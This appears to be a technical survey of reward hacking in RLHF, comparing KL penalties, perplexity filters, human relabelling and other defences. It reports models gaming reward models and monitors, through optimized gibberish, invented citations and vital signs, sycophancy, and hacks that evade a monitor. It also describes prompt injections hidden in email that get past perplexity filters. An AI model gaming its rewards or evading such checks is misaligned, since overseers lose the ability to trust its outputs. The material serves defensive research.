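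The text a language model assigns the highest probability is often bad. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses with a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, and the most likely texts tended to be extremely repetitive or nonsensical. The paper calls this the likelihood trap. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that when a language model always chose the most probable next token, an average of 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

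Repetition lowers perplexity. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each copy of a sentence makes the next one more probable. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average loss of 3 nats per token the first time and 0.1 in each later copy. Ten copies average 0.39 nats per token, so repeating the sentence cuts the perplexity from about 20 to 1.5. If the penalty uses the total loss instead of the average, very short answers receive the smallest penalties. A 300-token explanation at 2 nats per token totals 600 nats, while "I don't know" might total 10.

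Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that good text is about as surprising as typical human text. Human quality ratings across several tasks gave preliminary support for this. The proposal suggests a two-sided penalty, like the typicality test for images, on text that is either too predictable or too surprising. Such a penalty would discourage empty repetition.

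### Gibberish is easier to catch than fluent text

The most striking failures of reward models involve text that no reader would mistake for an answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models would score highly. The search received only the scores and could not inspect the models. The researchers then compared eight pieces of gibberish for each of 100 prompts with an answer from GPT-5. They ran two versions of the search against each reward model:

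| Reward model | Mean score, GPT-5 answers | Mean score, random tokens | Mean score, optimized gibberish | Gibberish scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama version | 17.5 | −3.4 | 33.6 and 43.8 | 97.6% and 100% |
| Skywork, Qwen version | 8.1 | −7.9 | 16.9 and 14.8 | 97.9% and 92.9% |

The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random tokens almost never scored higher than GPT-5's answers, so unfamiliarity alone did not produce the high scores, and the search had to find particular patterns. In one version, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored well below GPT-5's answers on average, and the score jumped only when the reward model received all 2,048 tokens.

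Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented the gibberish. The largest average lead over GPT-5 was 26 points. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would cancel that lead once the divergence reached 263 nats. If the reference policy gave each gibberish token a probability of one in 100,000, 23 tokens would reach that total. But much of the gibberish was repetitive, so later tokens might be far more predictable, and most of the divergence could come at the start, as it did for the teacher that learned to stay silent.

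A perplexity filter is a natural defence against gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one on prompts containing optimized nonsense that made chatbots answer harmful requests. It caught nearly all of them on five models. They also tested a stricter version that checks short stretches of text, so that a long normal passage can't hide a strange one. The first filter flagged 6% of ordinary prompts and the stricter one flagged 9%, which the researchers considered too many to reject outright.

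The attack mostly stopped working when it also had to keep perplexity low. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of optimizing text and left open whether better optimizers would succeed. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported an attack that got past a perplexity filter on a model with strong safety training.

Fluent attacks can get past a perplexity filter without being optimized to do so. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions hidden in an email or calendar event could make Google's Gemini model reveal a user's private data. With a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, although they had built it without taking the filter into account. In their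 tests on older Gemini models, a similar filter caught 68 to 90% of gibberish attacks but did poorly against attacks in natural language.

Ordinary text also varies too much in perplexity for a single threshold to work. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that one attack raised the maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples, and concludes that a perplexity filter may be useful alongside other defences but is not practical alone.

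A perplexity filter would probably block strings of nonsense from the assistant but let invented citations through. A KL penalty already penalizes nonsense, so adding the filter may mainly block exploits that were unlikely anyway.

### Does a policy in training search as hard as an attacker?

Tests that use dedicated attackers may overstate the danger that a policy will learn to get around the penalty. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used automated searches and human attackers to break 12 well-known language-model defences, fully or substantially. A dedicated attacker sets out to defeat the defence, may have access to its internal workings, and can keep changing methods. A policy in training usually learns only from scores and starts from ordinary answers, so it may never come across a rare exploit.

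A policy gets a very large number of attempts to get around the penalty. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) limits its simulated attacker to ten rounds of queries, whereas each training step in the gibberish experiments used 512 scored responses. When the reward includes the penalty, the policy is also always searching against the current defence, which makes the attack adaptive.

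Training experiments give mixed evidence. Dai and colleagues used a fixed test for unsupported tokens, and the gold score kept rising during training, so evasion did not undo the benefit. But in Ye and colleagues' work, a frozen discriminator soon failed.

The absence of evasion in one run is also weak evidence that a longer run or a better optimizer wouldn't produce it. Shi and colleagues compared attacks designed around each defence with attacks that ignored it. The tailored attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the attacks that ignored the defence worked better, possibly because the defence obscured which changes were helping the search for tailored attacks. The defence was therefore still vulnerable in those cases. Some robustness studies omit tailored attacks, including *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests language models used as judges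 and leaves such attacks to future work.

### Combining tests

If two detectors each miss 1% of exploits and their misses are independent, only one exploit in 10,000 passes both. If they miss the same exploits, the second detector adds nothing. Two filters that both measure fluency will probably miss many of the same exploits, so it helps to combine tests that use different information.

The strongest defence in Shi and colleagues' tests compared the action Gemini was about to take with the user's request, and never received the text in which the attacker had hidden instructions. If a user asked for a summary and Gemini tried to send an email, the check could flag the mismatch however persuasive the hidden text was. The defence was weaker when the attacker's goal resembled the user's. Similarly, a program that looks up each of the assistant's citations in a library catalogue would be unaffected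 by how natural the citation looks.

Training against known attacks also helps, but unevenly. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks involving email but not calendar events. The best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% for the previous model to 53.6% with email, but only from 100% to 94.6% with calendar events.

Developers can also keep one detector out of the reward and use it only for monitoring, so the policy gets no direct benefit from fooling it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found some support for this in images. When they optimized unfamiliar images against seven other detectors, their own detector's AUROC fell only from 0.943 to between 0.914 and 0.940. It fell to 0.862 when they targeted it directly. If developers discard runs that the monitor flags, they still select somewhat for policies that fool it, but choosing among 20 runs applies far less pressure than training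 on millions of scored answers.

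## Should unfamiliar inputs be sent to real human raters?

A penalty on unfamiliar answers suppresses good ones along with bad ones. Developers can instead ask people to judge the unfamiliar answers. In experiments, a small number of well-chosen labels improved training about as much as a far larger set. But this works only when the raters can recognize a bad answer, and repeated labelling has so far reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

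### The loop and its budget

Developers run the policy, use a detector to flag the answers least like the human model's training data, and ask raters to compare them with ordinary answers. They add the comparisons to the training data, retrain the human model, and refit the detector so that the newly labelled kinds of answer count as familiar. Then they resume training the policy. If the assistant begins to answer in Portuguese, for example, comparisons from raters who read Portuguese can train the human model to score those answers, whereas a penalty would keep discouraging them.

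A few human labels can expose a reward model's confident mistake. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scores the answer with invented citations 4 points above the clear answer, so it predicts that raters will prefer the invented citations 98.2% of the time. If that were right, there would be a 1.3% chance that at least two of ten raters would choose the clear answer. But raters who notice that the citations are invented would choose the clear answer about seven times in ten.

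Finding such mistakes takes more work. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 answers per round, the detector flags 10% of them, and each comparison takes a rater three minutes. Labelling every flagged answer would take 500 hours. Developers who can pay for only 50 hours get 1,000 labels. They can either raise the threshold until the detector flags only the strangest 1% of all answers, or label a random tenth of the answers flagged at the original threshold. The higher threshold may waste labels on gibberish that a KL penalty would have blocked.

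In Dai and colleagues' first run, the error rate was 42% on flagged pairs and 24% on the rest. As a rough estimate from those rates, 1,000 labels on flagged pairs would expose about 420 mistakes, compared with about 260 for labels on random pairs. But most of the mistakes would be in pairs the detector never flagged, so some of the labels should go to those.

Labels are also wasted on answers that no good policy would give. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses training on a fixed dataset and concludes that labels should ideally reduce uncertainty about the states the best policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the proposed method picks uncertain states from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable.

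### Judging behaviour before anyone carries it out

An agent that manages files may delete a folder before a rater sees the flag. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, in which a user judges imagined behaviour instead. A generative model, trained on recordings of the environment, produces short sequences of states and actions. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts only after this process ends.

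To choose a sequence τ to ask about, the program maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here *p* is the generative model's probability for the sequence, and a larger λ makes the questions more realistic. The program uses four versions of *J*:

- Disagreement among several copies of the reward model, which finds cases where a label would teach it most.
- High predicted reward, which finds behaviour that the reward model may overrate.
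- Low predicted reward, which collects examples of danger.
- Difference from the sequences that the user has already labelled.

The clearest results come from a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. In the first demonstrations, the agent moved up and to the right into the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted high reward for going further in that direction. The early high-reward questions therefore landed in the empty corner beyond the goal. After the user labelled that corner neutral, the high-reward questions clustered inside the goal.

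The reward model's false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states it classed as good, fell to a low level. The model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only for states the agent had reached detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

ReQueST also did better on two other tasks. One was classifying handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in training and 0 to 4 in testing, although ReQueST's generative model had learned from all ten digits. The other was a car-racing game played from images, where only realistic questions worked well. On the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST lost its advantage when the test conditions matched the training conditions. The users in all three tasks were programs with access to the correct labels.

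Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with paid contractors. Their agent collected apples in a simulated 3D arena with a cliff edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to train the generative model and 10 hours rating 700 imagined clips. In the cliff task, this approach produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the contractors caused all the falls during training. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. The standard agent collected all three but fell more than 900 times while learning.

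Developers can show a chatbot's new answer to a rater before any user reads it, so they don't need a simulator. For an agent with tools, they need a model that predicts what each tool would do, and a rater's label is only as reliable as those predictions.

### Fresh labels in language-model training

Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons in several rounds for Anthropic's assistant in 2022. One round is often not enough, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), because the first reward model learns from the initial policy's answers, which mostly deserve low scores, and so becomes unreliable on the higher-scoring answers that appear later. The survey describes repeated labelling as effective but expensive and slow.

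Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured the effect over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances if the policy restarted from the original model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

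Pooling the labels from every round worked best. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, even though both had the same number of labels. Labels on the current policy's answers therefore helped by more than just adding data. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used much shorter rounds, updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Their algorithm uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a one-round method that used 200,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and also judged the finished policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have scored higher.

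Choosing carefully which pairs get human labels helps even when the answers don't change. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair in a dialogue dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. They then found pairs where the reward model contradicted or barely supported GPT-4o's label, and replaced many of those labels with human ones from the original dataset. Human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Policies trained on the corrected data beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs and 55.7% when every label was human.

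### Does retraining remove the exploit?

Retraining can correct known exploits but leave others that the policy can learn. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, by which point about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

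In another run, a language model identified 20 habits that the reward model appeared to favour. The researchers used this list to build about 15,000 new comparisons. In each one, a high-scoring reply with none of the habits was ranked above a reply with at least one. They added these comparisons to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the researchers trained a policy on the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. A new search found habits that were mostly different from those found earlier.

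This is good evidence that correcting a list of known exploits isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against asking human raters, because nobody labelled the new comparisons by hand. The researchers chose the preferred replies partly by the old reward model's scores, so the new data could repeat that model's other mistakes. They also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement over several rounds.

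### Asking a stronger model first

Developers can also send unfamiliar cases to a stronger language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for instance, describes giving language models nearly the same labelling guidelines as human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues consulted a strong language model during reinforcement learning only on comparisons where the reward model was uncertain.

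Their reward model receives two answers together and estimates the difference in quality. It also represents the pair as a list of features φ and computes an uncertainty *u*:

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

The sum covers the training pairs, *p_i* is the predicted probability that the first answer in a pair wins, and λ and τ are constants. Suppose both constants are 1 and a new pair has a single feature of size 1. If 100 training pairs had the same feature and the model gave each answer a 50% chance of winning, Σ is 1/26 and *u* is 1.02. If no training pair had the feature, *u* is 1.41. With a threshold of 1.3, only the pair with the unseen feature goes to the judge, which was DeepSeek-R1.

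A pair can also be uncertain because people would split evenly on it. The formula for *u* leaves out this uncertainty, since a better judge can't remove a difference of opinion.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that uses differences in style to mislead reward models:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
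| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time. At 44.1%, the run with uncertain pairs took 3,007 seconds and the run with random pairs took 2,615. Interpolating between the random results gives about 78.5% at 3,007 seconds, still well below 81.9%.

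The gains were smaller in the policies that Xu, Lu and colleagues trained. The win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 28.1% with no judge, 28.5% when a random 17.5% of pairs were sent to the judge, and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% were sent.

A stronger model is much faster than a person. The judge handled the 5,270 uncertain pairs in the 44.1% run in about 40 minutes, while a person spending three minutes on each would need more than 260 hours. But the judge is also a learned model with its own unfamiliar inputs, and a policy can learn to exploit it, as happened with the policy that earned top marks for praising its own refusals. A person can get new information, for example by looking up a citation or asking a colleague. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators and adding their labels to the training data.

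### When the raters are the weak point

Developers freeze a human model partly so that the policy can't influence its judges, and collecting new labels from raters gives it a way to do so again. If labelling and training alternate in separate rounds, the policy stays fixed while raters work, so it can't adapt to them. But the retrained reward model then favours whatever persuaded them.

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are persuasive but wrong, and the rest are sound. Raters prefer the persuasive answers to a standard answer 80% of the time and the sound ones 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the persuasive answers score 0.98 points higher than the sound ones. After a single round, the best KL-penalized policy would give persuasive answers 27% of the time at β = 0.5 and 88% of the time at β = 0.2.

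Raters may also be least reliable on the cases sent to them, because answers that are new to the reward model are often new to raters too. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which even psychiatrists using a shared, calibrated rubric agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge an agent that manages a public transit system or a long course of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognize.

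The less accurate the raters are, the more labels each comparison needs. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine raters is right about 95% of the time, so 1,000 labels are enough for 111 comparisons. If each is right only 60% of the time, the same reliability takes about 65 raters, and 1,000 labels are enough for only 15 comparisons. Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

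### Incentives to trigger or avoid the flag

If flagging an answer changes its expected reward, the policy has an incentive to seek or avoid flags. When raters are stricter than the reward model, training favours exploits that the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalizing flagged samples taught models to hack in ways their monitor did not flag. When raters are more lenient, training favours answers strange enough to be flagged and sent to a rater.

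Answers that raters don't have time to label can create the same problem. If the training program gives them a default reward of 0, an answer that the reward model would have scored −2 gains 2 points by being flagged as unfamiliar. A policy that triggers more flags than raters can handle will receive this default more often. Leaving unlabelled answers out of the update removes that gain.

Xu, Lu and colleagues' router could create a subtler incentive. It treats the judge's verdict as nearly certain, so a win at 99% confidence counts as a lead of 4.6 points. If the reward model had given the same answer an 80% chance of winning, the lead would have been only 1.4. Flagging therefore increases both the reward for a win and the penalty for a loss, which favours flagged answers if the judge tends to prefer them.

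### Keeping raters out of the policy's reach

The most direct safeguard is to use raters who never interact with the agent. They read recorded answers, and the policy gets no information about who will judge each one. Developers assign the answers to raters at random and mix flagged answers with ordinary ones. This would prevent the targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues observed, but it wouldn't stop a single persuasive answer from misleading most readers.

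Raters therefore also need evidence from sources the policy can't write to or edit. In the booking example, a log of the failed tool call would show that the confirmation was false. For citations, raters need a library catalogue and enough time to use it. In ReQueST, raters judge imagined behaviour, which protects them from the real consequences of an action, but they still have to recognize the danger in what they see.

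Developers can measure how often raters fail by planting known exploits among the answers. If raters accept 30 of 100 planted exploits, the true failure rate on exploits of that kind is probably between 22% and 40%. A second group, with more time and expertise, can check a sample of the labels and judge the final policy. Developers should never use this group's labels in training, just as they shouldn't train on a detector kept only for monitoring.

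Raters should also be able to say that they can't judge an answer. A forced guess would enter the training data as a preference, and the retrained human model would then treat that kind of answer as familiar even though nobody had understood it. Developers can leave answers that raters couldn't judge out of the update and keep applying the distance penalty to them.

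## When is it better to loosen or replace the penalty?

Loosening the KL penalty makes sense when the score is reliable and the task needs answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Training on mathematics with checkable answers often meets both conditions, and many developers have dropped the penalty for it. When the score comes from a learned judge, dropping the penalty can ruin the policy, so several methods from 2026 change how training uses the score or correct the score itself. Each method depends on its own assumption about the score's errors.

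### What staying close costs

Under the KL penalty, an answer with reference probability *p* must score about β log(1/*p*) points higher than a common answer to become as likely. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million answer needs 1.4 more points. The deduction is much larger for long reasoning. If training doubles the probability of each token in a 1,000-token solution, the log-ratio is 693 nats and the deduction is 69 points. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one cannot offset that deduction.

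*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a similar drawback in robot navigation. Removing the penalty improved performance, probably because the policy could adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its pretraining data. The training algorithm still restrained the policy in other ways, by limiting each update and leaving much of the network frozen.

### Why reasoning models could drop it

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training models to reason at length, removed the KL penalty on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaced the reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with a known solution, because reward models are prone to hacking. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in dropping the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of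 GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

Research practice is still divided in 2026. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO with an exact-match reward as its default. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, recommends a KL weight of at least 0.001. It describes runs in which reward and KL divergence keep rising while performance on held-out tasks falls, typically between steps 100 and 300.

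DAPO's argument for dropping the penalty depends on its choice of reward. A rule that checks the final answer works equally well however strange the reasoning before it, but a learned model may not. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested both kinds of reward in the gradient regularization paper. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, scoring answers either with a rule or with a language model that had the correct solution in front of it. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

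| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Dropping the KL penalty did no harm with the rule, but with the judge it left the larger model far worse than before training. The researchers saw policies trained without the penalty fool the judge with superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags. They did not tune the KL weight of 0.05 for these tasks, so a tuned penalty might do better than the table shows.

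Even a perfect checker doesn't protect abilities it doesn't test. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a KL weight of zero, the objective no longer depends on the starting model, so training can erase unrelated abilities. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), heavier KL penalties during mathematics training better preserved the model's ability to predict text from an earlier training stage, but greatly reduced mathematics performance. Continuing to train on that text alongside the mathematics also preserved the ability, with a smaller loss in mathematics performance.

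Removing a KL term can also destabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rate rose during training when rewards were sparse and the KL term was removed. But that term measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest answers, so the result isn't evidence for staying near a fixed reference.

### Preferring scores that survive small changes

Gradient regularization replaces the assumption that the score is accurate near the reference policy with the assumption that sharp peaks in the score are mistakes. If *J* is the policy's average proxy reward, training maximizes

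$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where ∇*J* measures how quickly the reward changes as the network's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient favours flat regions, where a small change in the parameters barely changes the average reward.
2. A small change in the parameters produces slightly different answers, so in a flat region similar answers should have similar scores.
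3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a large jump in the proxy reward must be an error. Avoiding such jumps keeps the policy where the proxy is more accurate.

To put numbers on the third step, suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.1, but their proxy scores differ by more than 3. If a tenth of the policy's answer pairs are like this, the proxy's average Bradley-Terry loss is at least 0.037 higher than the true reward's.

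The training program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce the gradient's size. This lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained general assistants of three sizes on learned reward models. Policies trained with a tuned KL penalty beat reference answers 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of the time, compared with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for those trained with gradient regularization and no KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a policy that exploited its biases would have scored well.

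The proof assumes a policy that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, which a language model does not do. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A more serious problem for human models is that the score may be wrong over a wide, flat region. For example, if raters preferred agreement, the reward model may overrate every polite way of confirming a user's mistake, and small changes in wording would not reveal the error. The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour such regions, though they did not observe this.

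### Moving the reference during training

The same researchers found that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy also led to flatter regions. On Reddit summaries, resetting the reference every 200 steps raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also helped two other models, but the strongest model's win rate barely changed, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

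In theory, resets only loosen the penalty. If each round of training reaches its best policy, *k* rounds multiply the reference probability by exp(*r*/β) *k* times, so the result is

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the best policy for a single round at a weight of β/*k*. But as mentioned earlier, resets worked better than lowering β in the experiments, and they reached a higher gold score even when the proxy reward was similar. Within each round, the gradient kept shrinking after the proxy reward had levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's answers fell with it. The benefit therefore seems to come from the route training takes, and it requires many extra steps.

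Repeatedly replacing the reference can weaken the penalty. In the earlier three-answer example, a weight of 5 holds the invented citations at 2.5%. By the formula, five full rounds at that weight, with the reference replaced between rounds, are equivalent to one round at a weight of 1, which raises the invented citations' share to 50%. If the reference is meant to preserve the starting model's abilities, *What Broke & Why* advises keeping the original and either raising β or stopping earlier.

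### Hedging against errors in the score

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but "does not repair the proxy itself." They assume instead that the proxy's errors over all possible answers to a question add up to at most a budget δ. Any set of true rewards *s* within that budget of the scores *r* is possible, and the policy should minimize its worst regret:

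$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\sum_i |s_i-r_i|\le\delta}\left[\max_i s_i-\sum_i \pi_i s_i\right]$$

Regret is the best answer's true reward minus the policy's. A more common approach maximizes the worst possible true reward, but this penalizes concentrating on one answer regardless of how the proxy ranks it. The regret version concentrates on the top-ranked answer and spreads some probability to its closest competitors as δ grows.

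For training, the researchers turn this into a bonus for sampled answers that score highly but have a low probability relative to others in their group. The objective contains no KL penalty, but distance still matters because the budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

In Wang and colleagues' test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, their method raised the gold score by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-reward method. InfoRM and BSPO, which did well in their developers' own experiments, reached peak gains of 0.87 and 0.96. None of the methods had an explicit KL penalty, so the test doesn't show whether hedging beats one. The gold score eventually declined under every method, and Wang and colleagues say they used a stronger reward model to help tune theirs.

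The exact rule also ignores how often the reference policy gives each answer. In the three-answer example, the only error is the 5 points given to the invented citations. A budget of 6 exceeds that error, but the rule still gives the invented citations 83% of the probability. Doubling the budget lowers this to 58%, and no budget lowers it below a third, because the most cautious policy under this rule splits its probability evenly among the three answers. A KL penalty can do much better here because it takes into account that the reference policy rarely invents citations.

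### Labelling what training would amplify

Human labels can correct the judge's scores before training starts, if developers choose the right answers to label. If the reference policy invents citations in 1% of its answers, a sample of eight answers will contain no invented citations 92% of the time. Developers could instead train a trial policy on the uncorrected judge and label its answers, but nearly all of these may exploit the judge in the same way.

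*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called envelope sampling. The method considers every possible true reward within a chosen distance of the judge's scores, and the best KL-penalized policy for each one. It takes the highest probability that any of these policies gives each answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to draw answers from the trial policy and reject many of its most common ones.

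Their theorem explains the choice. Let *h* be the true reward, *r* the corrected score and ρ the distribution from which developers draw answers to label. With a KL weight of β, the policy trained on *r* falls short of the best possible value of the penalized true objective by at most

$$\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

Here *C* is the largest possible ratio of an answer's probability under a policy trained on *h*, *r* or a mixture of them to its probability under ρ. The envelope minimizes the worst-case value of *C*. The method complements the penalty because, at a given *C*, halving β requires halving the variance of the remaining error to keep the same guarantee.

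The researchers tested it on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after receiving eight labelled notes. After training on the revised judge, the results were:

| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
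|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the harm, but training barely improved quality overall. A stronger language model did both the labelling and the evaluation in place of physicians.

The effect was clearer in a simplified sycophancy test with only two possible answers per question. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels drawn from the starting model, but fell to 2.1% with 256 envelope labels.

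The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected score both lie within the chosen distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers typically can't verify this. If the judge badly underrates an unusual but excellent answer, sampling from the envelope may hardly ever produce it. The experts' labels don't help either if the experts make the same mistake as the judge.

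### Using the reference to correct the score

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with a constraint that a program can check. One user asked what a piece of code does and required that no word appear more than five times. After ordinary training, a model replied with the single word "config", which passed the check.

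Their method, CALIF, also measures how natural an answer would be if the constraint weren't there. The reference policy computes ℓ, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given only the request. Before training, the same policy writes one answer with the constraint and one without it, and the values of ℓ for these answers set a lower limit ℓ₀ and an upper limit ℓ₁. If *v* is the checker's score and ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward is

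$$R=\begin{cases}v & \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

The upper limit prevents the likelihood trap described earlier. When the researchers simply rewarded likelihood, answers became repetitive, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a 10-point scale.

Across five model settings, ordinary training raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF reached only 34.6% but kept quality at 4.59. A KL penalty could not match this trade-off on the smallest model. At a weight of 0.05, it fully preserved quality but raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

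CALIF's main runs used a KL weight of 0.001. With the weight at zero, it still improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality. Even then, CALIF depends on the reference model, which is built into its reward. The method assumes that the reference model already answers the plain request well and that the likelihood of its answers is a good guide to quality. A fluent answer with invented citations could fall within the likelihood limits and earn the bonus, while an unusually good answer could fall below them and lose it. The main reward came from a program, so the experiment doesn't show how well CALIF would work with a learned human model.

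### Choosing the strength

The right KL weight depends on how reliable the score is, how costly an error would be, and how much novelty the task needs. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a routine answer with a score of 0. Once in 1,000 attempts it gives a better answer, which correctly scores 2, and once in a million it produces a worthless exploit that scores 5. Developers want the better answer to overtake the routine one and the exploit to stay rarer than the routine one. The best-policy formula gives these limits:

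| Situation | β must be below | β must be above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Better labels reduce the exploit's score to 3 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
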